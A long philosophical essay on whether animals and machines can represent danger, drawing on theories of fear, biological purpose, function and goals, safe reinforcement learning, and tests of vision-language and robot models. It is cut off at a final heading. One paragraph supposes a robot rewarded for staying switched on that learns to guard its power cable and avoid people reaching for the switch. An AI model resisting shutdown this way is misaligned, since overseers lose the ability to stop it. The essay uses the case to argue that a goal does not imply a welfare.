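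LeDoux also distinguishes between knowing about a danger and being afraid, according to the summary of his 2021 account in *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*. Someone who sees a snake may use general knowledge to recognise it as a snake and as dangerous. She becomes afraid only when she also draws on memories of her own life and is aware that the snake could harm *her*. On this view, every emotion involves awareness of oneself.

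If he is right, a mouse's running does not show that it is afraid, and a perceptual theory of fear cannot show that the mouse represents danger. The findings about the periaqueductal grey fit his view well, since they explain how a mouse starts to run without appealing to any feeling.

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in rats, thought that the ancient circuits themselves produce raw feelings of fear. He pointed out that animals flee when researchers electrically stimulate the periaqueductal grey and will try to avoid the stimulation, and that people have reported terror when surgeons stimulated the same region. LeDoux can answer that those people also had a cortex, which may have turned its effects into fear. But the animals' efforts to avoid the stimulation still need explaining, and an obvious explanation is that it feels unpleasant.

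Michael Fanselow, another psychologist who studies defensive behaviour, objects to dividing fear in two. He thinks one system produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling, and that it is a mistake to reserve the name "fear" for the part that only people can report. Other accounts treat fear as a matter of degree. According to *The ecology of human fear*, Darwin described a gradient from attention to extreme terror, and research on rodents distinguishes potential, distant and close threats. An animal near the bottom of such a scale might be a little afraid without thinking about itself.

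This last disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, but LeDoux's claim about memory is not. Some people with severe amnesia cannot recall any episode from their lives but still seem frightened when something threatens them. LeDoux could say that they retain enough general knowledge of themselves to be afraid. But then fear would not require memories of one's own past, and it would be harder to explain why an animal that keeps track of where its body is and what is coming towards it lacks enough knowledge of itself to be afraid.

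LeDoux's account of the snake also separates recognising danger from feeling fear, which critics and defenders of animal minds often treat together. The woman recognises that the snake is dangerous before she is afraid, and could do so without ever becoming afraid. So even if LeDoux is right that mice have no fear, they might still represent hawks as dangerous. He would probably add that recognising danger depends on stored general knowledge, and the experiments have not shown that mice have any about hawks.

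## Whether danger requires a being with ends of its own

A woman who recognises that a snake is dangerous knows that its bite would be bad for somebody. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from a staircase avoids a fall that would break it, but its owner would seem to bear the loss. One old explanation of this difference is that living things have ends of their own and machines do not. If that is right, and only a being with such ends can take something to be dangerous, no machine can do so, however flexibly it behaves.

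### Living things as natural ends

Immanuel Kant used *natural end*, or natural purpose, to mean a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". Weber and Varela (2002) explain in *Life after Kant* that the parts of such a thing exist through and for one another, and also produce one another. A tree's leaves make the sugar its roots use to grow, and the roots take up the water the leaves need. The gears of a watch also serve one another, but they don't make one another, and a watch exists to tell somebody the time.

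Kant distinguished this kind of purpose from usefulness. People sail on rivers, but he rejected the idea that rivers exist for sailing. He held that human minds can make sense of organisms only by thinking of them as having purposes, and that no future Newton would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. He did not claim to have discovered that organisms really have purposes. If he was right, calling a mouse a natural end describes how we have to think about mice, but it doesn't yet show that a mouse has something a driving system lacks.

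Aristotle is less guarded. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Human Good*, explains his view by distinguishing a thing's purpose, which is what it does, from its function, which is how it does it. A radio's purposes include playing music and reporting the news. Its function is to pick up electromagnetic waves and make them audible, and whatever maintains or improves its ability to do so is good for it. An organism's function is to maintain its own form. It constantly wears out and rebuilds itself from food, and it passes its form on to others by reproducing.

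On this definition, damp is bad for a radio in much the same sense as starvation is for a mouse, so things can be good or bad for nonliving objects too. Korsgaard points to two other differences between organisms and radios. Organisms maintain their own forms, whereas a radio needs somebody to repair it. Organisms also ordinarily do nothing but maintain their forms, while a radio plays music for someone else.

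### How a threat becomes something to avoid

Too much water is bad for a cactus, but the cactus presumably doesn't perceive it as bad. Korsgaard thinks that ends of action came into the world with animals. Korsgaard (2011) notes in *Interacting with Animals* that even single cells recoil from some things in ways that help them survive, but about 600 million years ago some organisms began to form representations of their surroundings. An animal that saw a predator coming but felt no inclination to act would have been no safer for having seen it. Perception therefore had to come with attraction and aversion, and hunger, pain, fear and security came with them.

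Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, adds that animals function partly *by* taking what is good for them as the ends of their actions. A hawk is bad for a mouse whether or not the mouse notices it. Once the mouse perceives the hawk as something to get away from, getting away becomes the mouse's end. (Its perception would be much like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states, which both describe and direct.)

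Her account allows for mistakes. Antifreeze tastes sweet, so a dog may well drink it, although it can destroy the dog's kidneys. But her account doesn't explain how an animal perceives danger in particular. A harmless, bitter leaf is also something to avoid, so an animal could sort things into attractive and aversive without distinguishing what could kill it from what merely tastes bad.

In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a 2025 manuscript, Korsgaard argues that everything good is good *for someone*, and that goodness is a relation rather than a property. Carrots are good for rabbits, but not for cats, because they suit something in a rabbit's nature. Danger is also a relation, because it is always danger to someone.

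Korsgaard also holds that the good came into existence with life. This seems at first to conflict with the *Précis*, which says that organisms have a function only from their own point of view, which arose when conscious selves evolved. Microbes lived for billions of years before any animal was conscious, and it is unclear for whom anything was good then. Her answer may be that goodness for someone *appears* as a kind of goodness only to creatures that see some things as worth aiming at. Sunlight would then already have stood in the right relation to early microbes, though nothing yet saw it as good. But by "someone" she primarily means a human being or an animal, so it is uncertain whether a poison could have been dangerous to those microbes in the sense that matters here.

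Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects to what Korsgaard builds on this account. Korsgaard argues that people who act rationally must regard achieving their ends as good from everyone's point of view, and hence as part of a common good that others have reason to respect. They must then regard the ends of other people and animals in the same way. Godfrey-Smith thinks this argument confuses seeing why an action makes sense for someone with having a reason to help them. A thief who takes a poorly guarded bicycle may expect anyone to see why taking it makes sense for someone in his position, but he need not think that anyone else, least of all the owner, has a reason to help him.

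This is a good objection to her ethics, but it doesn't challenge her account of how animals come to have ends. It also affects whether danger to others gives us a reason to act. If Godfrey-Smith is right, someone can recognise that a hawk is bad for a mouse, and that the mouse has every reason to run, without having any reason to help the mouse.

### Jonas and the enactivists

Hans Jonas thought that living things had ends before there were animals. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only by exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it dies if it stops. Its existence is therefore always at risk and is, in Jonas's phrase, its own achievement. Weber and Varela explain that, for Jonas, even the simplest living things are concerned with not perishing and therefore have a perspective on the world.

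Di Paolo, in *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, a review of Jonas's 1966 book, describes how metabolism already divides an organism's surroundings into what matters for staying alive and what doesn't. Animals that move about have to cross a distance to get what they need, which takes time. On Jonas's account, need then develops into desire for what the animal hasn't yet reached and fear of danger.

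Biologists arrived at a similar picture through the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A cell's chemical reactions build the membrane that keeps them together. Enactivists such as Varela and Di Paolo think that minds grow out of this kind of self-maintenance. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, on their view, standards of success come from an agent's need to maintain its own organisation rather than being imposed from outside.

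Jonas argues that we can know a bacterium is concerned about something because we know from our own case what it is to strive, and can recognise the same striving when a bacterium swims away from a harmful chemical. But people also see striving in a robot that rocks back and forth to free itself from the edge of a rug. Jonas would say they are wrong about the robot because it has no metabolism. His conclusion then rests on metabolism, and gets little support from our ability to recognise striving.

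*Living systems* objects that the original theory of autopoiesis treated life as a natural phenomenon like any other, without goals or purposes. Facts about how an organism and its environment interact do not justify enactivists in reintroducing purposes. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it, but hardly anyone thinks that a draught threatens something the flame is concerned about. Enactivists can exclude the flame because it doesn't produce its own parts and boundary as a cell does. They still need to explain why producing a boundary should give rise to concern when melting wax does not.

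### The argument from ends

These views suggest an argument against machines.

1. Danger is always danger to some being's good.
2. Only something organised around a good can represent danger as danger, and that good must be its own.
3. Only living things have a good of their own.
4. Artificial systems are not alive.
5. Therefore, artificial systems cannot represent anything as dangerous.

The first premise is true if we understand it broadly enough. People say that rust endangers a bridge. The bridge has no good in the relevant sense, but the people who drive across it do. Likewise, damage to a painting is a danger only because the painting matters to somebody. But the premise doesn't exclude the driving system, because the child who steps into the road has a good that the car could destroy, so the argument depends on the other premises.

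#### Danger to somebody else

The second premise is false if it means that whoever perceives a danger must be the one in danger. A lifeguard standing on dry sand can perceive the danger to a boy drifting into a rip current without being in danger herself. Similarly, a sheepdog may bark at an eagle circling over newborn lambs, even though the eagle is too small to carry off the dog.

A defender of this view can weaken it slightly, to the claim that representing danger to another requires caring about the other, and that only a being with ends of its own can care. The lifeguard wants to keep swimmers safe, and the dog is attached to the flock, so the current and the eagle each threaten something the perceiver cares about. A tide table also contains information about the current, but it has no ends that the current could frustrate.

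But one can represent something as dangerous to someone without caring about them. A man who poisons his uncle's tea with foxglove chooses it because he represents it as dangerous to his uncle. A vet who has come to dislike dogs still knows that chocolate is dangerous to them.

The poisoner and the vet do have other ends, and perhaps they first understood harm through their own injuries. Gibson thought that children begin by perceiving what things afford *them*. Someone who had never had anything to lose might be able to use the word "harm" correctly and still not fully understand it. This is plausible as an account of how people come to understand harm, and perhaps of how deeply they understand it, but it doesn't explain what makes the vet's thought about chocolate about danger to dogs. She would get it wrong if she judged by what chocolate does to her, so she has to know what it does to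 a dog's heart and that a dog needs its heart.

Di Paolo asks whether all animal values, including care of offspring, derive from metabolism, and says that Jonas gives no answer. Korsgaard's Aristotelian view better explains care of offspring, because it counts reproduction as part of an organism's function. Honeybees are a problem for both views. A worker that stings a bear at the hive usually dies of it, and workers rarely have offspring, so the attack serves neither her survival nor her reproduction. If defending the hive is nevertheless her end, an animal's ends can be directed at the good of others. If it is not her end, having a metabolism doesn't guarantee that what an animal does serves ends of its own. The bee must metabolise to sting, but this doesn't explain why the bear counts as a threat to the hive.

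A weaker version of the second premise still holds in these cases. A state represents danger to children only if facts about what harms children help explain what the state is for. Suppose engineers took a driving system with nothing at stake itself and trained it to avoid hitting anything heavier than 20 kilograms, whether or not the impact would hurt anybody. Its state would probably represent heavy obstacles. If they had instead trained it on how badly people would be hurt, so that it gave a cyclist more room than a steel bin of the same weight, its state would more plausibly represent danger to a person.

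At least one language model is sensitive to somebody else's danger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each, including "afraid". They then gave the model messages from a user who had just taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The messages differed only in the dose, and the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

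The model can't take Tylenol, so the danger was to the user. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the model's emotion patterns are not rooted in its relationship to its own viability. That is a good reason to doubt that the model is afraid for itself, but not to doubt that it represents a danger to the user, whose viability an overdose threatens. A better objection is that the pattern comes from stories about frightened characters, so it may represent that a situation is frightening, or that somebody in it is likely to be afraid, rather than that the dose is dangerous.

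#### Whether only living things have a good of their own

Enactivists disagree about the third premise. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of enactivism, on which genuine autonomy requires a metabolism, from softer versions that would accept synthetic self-maintenance. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes one demanding view, on which an artificial organism must have genuine metabolic needs, regulate its internal state, sense its own condition, have good and bad feelings that depend on whether it can survive, and act on those feelings.

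A robot might gather scrap metal and sunlight, use them to rebuild its worn parts, and fall to pieces within a week if it stopped. Some people would call it alive, in which case an artificial system can be alive and the fourth premise is false. Others would say it isn't alive because it has no cells, but it is hard to see why cells should matter if the robot keeps itself in existence as much as a mouse does. Either way, the argument excludes at most the machines that do not maintain themselves, which include driving systems and language models.

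The hard part is explaining why self-maintenance matters so much. According to Di Paolo, Jonas held that the purposes of a goal-seeking machine are derived and do not feed back into its constitution. A mouse that fails to find food is weaker for the next search, but losing a game leaves a chess program unchanged. This difference is real but less clear-cut for systems that learn. When a network does badly during training, the result changes the network itself, so failure does feed back into its constitution, although it usually makes the network better at its task, not weaker.

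*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that even if a language model replies that something makes it feel anxious, nothing has changed in its internal functioning, whereas an upset person is in a changed mental and physical state that affects how they react later. This is right if it means that a conversation doesn't ordinarily alter the model's trained connections. But the model's internal *activity* does change, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that artificially strengthening emotion patterns changed which activities the model preferred. They found no emotional state that persisted as continuous activity. But the model can draw on its earlier representations for as long as the conversation lasts, so earlier events can still affect what it does later, although none of this gives the model anything to lose.

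*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also suggests that computers may be able to simulate self-producing networks. Whether these would have ends depends on what a simulation is. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and perhaps a simulated cell that runs out of simulated food doesn't really starve. But if what matters is how the parts of a system depend on one another, that dependence might really exist inside the computer. Even then, the simulated cell would at best maintain itself within a simulation that technicians had to keep running.

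### How selection and learning give states a job

Something can be subject to standards without having a good of its own. A heart that beats irregularly is working badly, even though it has no concerns. On Millikan's view, this standard comes from the heart's history of selection. She would say the same of a state in a mouse's brain whose function is to occur when a predator is near.

Fred Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action only if the individual has learned it, so evolution alone is not enough. Butlin (2022) sets out Dretske's conditions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, it must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of that correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at pellets of various colours and finds the red ones tasty.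 Its brain already enters a particular state when it sees red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking. Dretske concludes that the state comes to represent red pellets and that the bird eats them because of what the state represents.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would perform actions, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer simple but unsatisfying. It identifies the cases Dretske wants to exclude but doesn't explain what learning adds. A better reason may be that learning makes a system less dependent on its designers' choices or its ancestors' circumstances.

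Nicholas Shea thinks a feature can get a function from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from contributing to an organism's survival. Selection and learning can make a feature persist because of its effects, and the feature then has the function of producing those effects. Shea does not say that everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons whoever comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Selection and learning differ from this case because they build complex systems that can reliably bring about certain outcomes.

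Training an artificial network seems to be learning in this sense. It keeps connections that have the right effects and changes those that don't. If a state in a driving system survived training because it helped the car avoid hitting people, it has a function and can be in error. A trained network is both artificial and the product of learning, since engineers build it and choose how it will learn but don't set the connections it ends up with. It is therefore a counterexample to Dretske's 1993 claim that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing can be both.

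#### From functions to goals

Functions belong to parts and states, and Butlin argues that a whole system needs a different sort of history to have a goal. He compares AlexNet, a program that learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories, with systems that learn from rewards. During training, AlexNet labelled each picture and then received the correct label. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next, so it could learn to label pandas but not to do one thing *in order to* bring about another.

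A system that learns from rewards can have ends of its own. Suppose a simulated car loses 1 point each time it slows down and 100 points if it hits someone. When it slows beside a parked van, it loses a point and gets no immediate reward. But over many runs, the car hits fewer people when it has slowed down first, and the learning method gradually credits the earlier slowing with this later benefit. The car comes to slow beside vans because doing so makes it less likely to hit someone. On the account Butlin defends, this is what it is to have a goal, and such a system is an agent in a minimal sense.

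In his view, a system is still an agent if engineers stop its learning once it performs well enough, because it still acts as it does as a result of the right kind of learning. But if they train a second system only to copy the first one's outputs, the copy is not an agent, even if the two always behave alike. When both slow down, for example, the original does so because slowing down was useful, while the copy does so because "slow down" was the right answer in its training examples.

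Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect what they receive next. He noted that developers were already adding training with rewards. By his test, a model trained with rewards over long sequences of actions could well have goals, so we can no longer learn much about leading models from his conclusion about prediction alone.

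Enactivists might accept all this and still deny that the goals are the system's *own*. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* grants that learning from rewards captures an important part of what it is to be subject to norms, because the system's own activity includes evaluating what it does. But engineers decided that the simulated car would lose 100 points for hitting someone. Although the mouse didn't choose to want to live either, enactivists count that end as its own because the mouse would cease to exist if it stopped pursuing it, whereas the car would still exist if it stopped pursuing its goals.

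### Swampman and the accidental network

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like Davidson, but he would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing. If functions come only from selection and learning, nothing in him would have a function yet. Butlin accepts that, on his own theory, Swampman would not be an agent at first.

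The difficulty is clearer in the case of a swamp mouse, which has no history of selection or learning. It appears on open ground with a hawk overhead, and it runs because its brain is exactly like an ordinary mouse's. On a purely historical theory, no state in its brain has the function of occurring when a predator is near, so it doesn't represent the hawk as dangerous. But the hawk is dangerous to it, and would kill it as surely as it would kill any other mouse. So being in danger can't depend on having a history of selection or learning.

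*With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends an alternative called the organisational approach, which explains biological purposes by how an organism maintains and determines itself. On this approach, the swamp mouse would have purposes from the start, because it breathes, digests and repairs itself as other mice do. An ordinary trained network does none of this, so it seems to lack such purposes. Historical and organisational theories therefore have the same implications for ordinary mice but different ones for the swamp mouse and the trained network.

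| | Selection or learning in its past | Maintains itself now |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | Yes | Yes |
| Swamp mouse | No | Yes |
| Trained network | Yes | No |
| Accidental network | No | No |

The machine counterpart of the swamp mouse is the accidental network. Suppose a company has trained a network to brake for pedestrians, and a fault in a discarded memory chip happens to produce exactly the same pattern of connections. Somebody puts the chip into a second car of the same model. A child steps out in front of each car, the same activity runs through both networks, and both cars stop. According to a historical theory, only the trained network represented anything.

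That is hard to believe, though a historical theorist can make it less so by pointing to what the theory explains. The trained network's parts work together because training kept what worked, while the accidental network works only by luck. But this explains how each network came to exist, not why each car braked today, when the causes of braking were the same in both cars.

The difference between the networks also need not last. If the accidental network continues to learn from feedback, its states will begin to acquire functions. Even if its connections never change, engineers may test it and keep it because it brakes for children, in which case they will have selected it for what it does. Copying a trained network doesn't raise the same problem. When a company copies one into a thousand cars, each copy has its connections because of how the original performed in training, just as a newborn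 mouse has its eyes because of how its ancestors' eyes performed.

Physical duplicates seem to have the same abilities, which is some reason to think that history matters less than Millikan and Dretske supposed. But they appealed to history to explain how a system can make mistakes, and giving it up altogether would leave that unexplained. If nothing in the accidental network has a function, nothing makes it a mistake for the network to brake for a plastic bag. The organisational approach can supply a standard of correctness for the swamp mouse, whose survival depends on recognising danger correctly, but not for the network, which isn't harmed by braking for plastic bags.

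### Having a function, a goal and a welfare

The argument from ends gets much of its appeal from using words like "end" and "purpose" for three different things, namely functions, goals and welfare. A function is what a part or a state is for. A goal is an outcome that a whole system directs its behaviour towards. A being has a welfare if things can go well or badly *for it*.

A heart has a function but no goal, and if it fails, the person is harmed rather than the heart. A program that learned to play a video game from the game's score has a goal on Butlin's account, but nobody has given a good reason to think losing is bad for the program. A woman under general anaesthetic isn't pursuing any goal, but a surgeon's mistake could be very bad for her. The swamp mouse has a welfare, although on a historical theory of function it has no functions yet.

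Those who agree that only living things have ends still disagree about which of them have a welfare. Korsgaard thinks that only beings with conscious selves have a final good, so an oak has no welfare in this sense, though things can be functionally good for it. Jonas attributed concern even to bacteria. If he is right, far more beings can be in danger than most people suppose, but it doesn't follow that they can represent danger, since a bacterium may have no way of detecting the bleach that is killing it.

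A system without a welfare can be in danger only in the sense that a bridge can. It may still represent that somebody else is in danger, but to do so it needs states that can be wrong about whether that individual will be harmed. States with functions can be wrong in this way. A goal gives the system something to do about the danger, such as stopping the car. A driving system could therefore have both such states and a goal, and be right or wrong about whether a child will be harmed, without having a welfare of its own.

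Inferring a welfare from a goal would be just as mistaken. If engineers rewarded a robot for every minute it stayed switched on, it might learn to guard its power cable and avoid anyone who reached for the switch. It would then have the goal of staying on, but this would not show that being switched off was bad for it. People might easily think it was, because dying usually is bad for animals that struggle to stay alive.

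Some researchers may still want to build machines that have something to lose, perhaps hoping they would understand danger better. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that such an artificial organism might be able to suffer and might have an interest in continuing to exist. If the argument from ends were sound, engineers would have to take that risk before any car could recognise that a child was in danger. They don't have to take it if functions and goals are enough for a car to do this, because the child already has a life to lose.

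## How trained systems represent danger

Engineers can train a car to stop for children without giving it any internal state that represents a child as being in danger. Training keeps whatever reduces collisions, which might be a representation of the danger or just a habit of slowing down near small upright shapes. To find out which a system has learned, researchers can test it in situations where the danger and its usual cues occur separately, or they can examine its internal states.

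### Rewards with a limit on harm

Many systems that control cars or robots learn from rewards, a method known as *reinforcement learning*. The simplest way to teach such a system to avoid harm is to deduct points when it causes some, as with the simulated car that lost 100 points for hitting someone. But engineers have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for an injury such as a broken leg. A car may hit people to save time if the penalty is too small, or never drive at all if it is too large.

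A common alternative is to count harm separately. Each step brings a reward, such as a point for making progress, and also a *cost*, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the goal of this kind of training, which in simplified notation is:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

*R* is the total reward for a trip and *C* is the total cost. E means the average over all the trips the system might make, and *d* is a limit the engineers choose. If *d* is 0.001, the system should collect as much reward as it can while averaging no more than one collision per thousand trips. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses this approach to plan the movements of self-driving cars. Because the limit applies to an average, a system could stay within it by being very careful on most trips and reckless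 on a few.

In practice, training usually turns the limit back into a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the system learns to maximise E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*), where λ is the number of points lost for each unit of *C*. Training raises λ when the system exceeds the limit and can lower it when the system stays below the limit. The engineers choose how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the penalty that keeps the system within that limit.

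A collision may happen several seconds after the decision that caused it, so the system also needs a way to predict costs. It often gets one from a second network called a *cost critic*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines what this network estimates for a situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + γ³*c*₃ + …]

Here *c*₃, for example, is the cost three steps from now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car is certain to hit something in three steps. The correct estimate is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the chance of the collision is one in ten, it is about 0.07. Training makes an action less likely if it leads to more cost than the critic estimated for that situation.

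A cost critic seems a good candidate for representing danger. It is trained to predict harm, so it can be wrong. Its output rises before any harm occurs and can rise for hazards that look nothing alike, but it is only a single number.

### Waiting to cross

Suppose a driving system is waiting to cross a busy road. Crossing gains 3 points, a collision loses 200, and waiting gains nothing. If the chance of a collision is 2 per cent, the expected result of crossing is 3 − (0.02 × 200) = −1, so the system waits. When a larger gap opens in the traffic and the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, the expected result is 3 − (0.005 × 200) = +2, and the system goes. It will cross whenever the chance is below 1.5 per cent.

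The 200-point collision penalty could be the result of training. With an earlier penalty of 100, the system would have crossed even at a 2 per cent risk of collision, for an expected gain of 1 point. If such crossings put it over its collision limit, training would have raised the penalty until they were no longer worth making.

The system behaves sensibly and responds to a real change in the danger, but the figure of −1 does not show what is dangerous. A 2 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist produces the same figure as a toll of 4 points on an empty road. The figure also does not show who is in danger. If every collision carries a penalty of 200, a lorry that might crush the car's passengers counts the same as a pedestrian whom the car might hit. Finally, the figure does not show what would remove the danger. The whole risk may come from one approaching van and disappear if the van turns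 off. The figure will change once the system has registered the turn, but it does not identify the van as the thing to watch.

A cost critic fills only part of this gap. It estimates expected harm separately from expected gain, so it can distinguish the toll from the cyclist, but not the lorry's threat from the pedestrian's. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that networks that predict total reward and total cost need complete retraining if engineers change what counts as a cost, even if the world works exactly as before. Suppose the engineers raise the cost of hitting a dog from 0 to 50. A human driver who was told about the change could brake for the next dog. The critic can't adjust in this way because it has learned how much cost tends to follow a situation, not which events produce it. The paper's method makes such changes easier by predicting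 what lies ahead separately from its cost.

The system may still represent more than a number. To predict collisions well, a network has to process positions and speeds, and its inner layers may distinguish the cyclist from the van even though its output doesn't. A nervous passenger who rates her worry from 1 to 10 also leaves out what she is worried about. We therefore have to look at what the inner layers contain and whether that affects what the system does.

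### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an early method that gives a learning system a separate network for predicting danger. The method is meant to keep the system from forgetting dangers it has learned to avoid. In a simple game Lipton and colleagues designed, a player earns more points higher up a hill but falls off after going too far. A standard learning network soon learned to stay back from the edge. It then had no recent falls to learn from, and eventually it began walking over the edge again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

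They therefore trained a second network, *F*, to predict the probability that a state would lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. It learned from a permanent store of the states that had come just before each catastrophe, so it did not forget them. During training, the system subtracted the prediction from the value that the main network was learning to assign to an action:

target = reward + best expected future value − λ*F*

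In this formula, λ is a fixed "fear factor". Lipton and colleagues set it to 40 in the hill game, so a 25 per cent predicted chance of catastrophe took 10 points off the target. The player eventually stopped falling. In a second game, balancing a pole on a cart, the method worked only if the warnings came early enough. In the runs where it failed, *F* was above zero only for the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the system scored more points but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest it may have been trading lives for points.

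In this method, "fear" affects only learning. During play, the system picks the action to which the main network gives the highest value, so it would still keep away from the edge if someone deleted *F* after training. The prediction of danger explains how the system came to avoid the edge, but the system doesn't use it when turning back. The same is true of a cost critic used only during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* also mentions a design that predicts reward and cost separately and weighs them at each decision. A system with that design more plausibly acts on a prediction of harm.

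Much recent research uses explicit cost limits instead of a fear signal, and tries to make training with them more reliable. The usual adjustments to λ can overshoot, making the system swing between too much caution and too little. *CSPO* (2026) reduces this overshoot by accounting for how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the network. Some researchers still use a fear signal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), the penalty comes from the agent's memory of earlier interactions.

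### A worker and an excavator

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports the best recent test of whether a trained system responds to a danger or to its usual cues. Zhou tested two vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on 355 pairs of edited photographs of building sites. In one picture of each pair, a worker stood within reach of an excavator, and in the other the same worker stood well clear of it. Zhou also made versions with no worker. Zhou told the models that the hazard depended on whether the worker was in or close to the machine's operating area, and asked them to answer "hazard" or "safe".

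| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL answered "hazard" | InternVL3.5 answered "hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker near the excavator | 85% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | 76% | 100% |
| No worker | 11% | 100% |

InternVL's answers didn't depend on the worker at all. Qwen's did, but mainly on whether there was one. Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker into danger did. (InternVL's underlying score showed a similar pattern, with a ratio of 3.2, but was always high enough for "hazard".)

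A system that is cautious about danger may reasonably give many false alarms, as a mouse does, but it should give fewer as the worker gets farther from the machine. Qwen still gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time in the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest away.

Zhou then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell near scenes from far ones. Given a random scene of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 82 per cent of the time for Qwen and 91 per cent for InternVL, compared with 68 and 63 per cent for the models' own hazard scores. The models therefore contained more information about the worker's position than they used. When Zhou made Qwen's decision depend partly on this information, the share of far scenes it correctly called safe rose from 36 to 58 per cent, and it caught no fewer near ones.

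Zhou's results are good evidence that these two models respond mostly to a worker and an excavator appearing together, but weaker evidence that the models represent the danger internally. A model can represent where a worker is without representing that he is safe. The classifier also did no better than chance on unedited photographs, so it may have relied on something peculiar to the edited ones.

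### Roads and accidents on video

Tests on road scenes show how a system can appear to recognise danger when it doesn't. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small vision-language models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. The models correctly judged whether a photograph contained a major hazard 88.0 to 89.2 per cent of the time. But 89.0 per cent of the photographs contained one, so a program that always answered "hazard" would have done about as well.

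The models did much worse on details. When Al Maruf and colleagues asked whether a risk was immediate or only latent, like a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, the models' answers matched the annotators' in at most 12.4 per cent of cases. Always answering "latent" would have matched 81 per cent. The mismatch may partly reflect different uses of the word "immediate", since it could describe almost any hazard on a busy road. That less easily explains why the model that was best at judging severity overall failed to identify any of the 58 most severe cases.

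*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, could warn of accidents in time. The models watched 481 videos that ended in an accident and 259 in which nothing went wrong. On the strictest measure, a model succeeded if its first warning named the right source of danger and came after the risk became visible but at least one second before the accident. The best model succeeded in 20.0 per cent of the accident videos.

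Models that detected more accidents also tended to give more false alarms, which could happen even if all the models recognised danger equally well and differed only in how readily they gave warnings. The difference between settings is more informative. In homes, where an accident usually begins with something out of the ordinary, the models caught a moderate share of accidents with few false alarms. On the road, where traffic just before a crash looks much like any other traffic, they gave warnings almost indiscriminately. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how much is going on in a scene without predicting whether it will lead to harm.

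### Robots that move towards the harm

The models in these tests only had to answer questions or give warnings, but Vo (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, studied three models that turn an image and an instruction into movements for a robot arm. Vo showed the models frames from about 1,500 videos of robots doing harm, from dropped mugs to kitchen fires and stabbings, and measured how unusual the changes in the models' internal states were compared with those during calm parts of the videos.

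The changes were largest when the harm became visible. But a falling mug also changes the picture quickly, and a model might react to that alone. When Vo compared frames with similar amounts of movement and visual change, the difference shrank to about a third in the parts of the models that process vision and language. The study's best sign that a model registered more than movement came from GR00T N1.7, whose language states remained unusual after the harm even when the comparison also matched the type of danger and the time since the video began.

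The models' actions didn't show much sensitivity to danger. In most of the tests, the first movement took the arm towards the place where the harm was happening. Vo suggests that the models may carry on with a task by default even when they have registered a danger, but cautions that the study did not compare these movements with movements in calm scenes. The instruction was also only to "complete the household task", and moving towards a burning pan could be the first step in putting a lid on it. (The arm itself was usually not what was in danger, either.)

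Even if a model registers a danger, the information has to reach the part that chooses what to do. Similarly, *Vision and Language* (2026) concludes that a vision-language model's representations can help a self-driving car plan safely, but that simply feeding them into the planning system doesn't achieve this.

### Driverless cars in a closed lane

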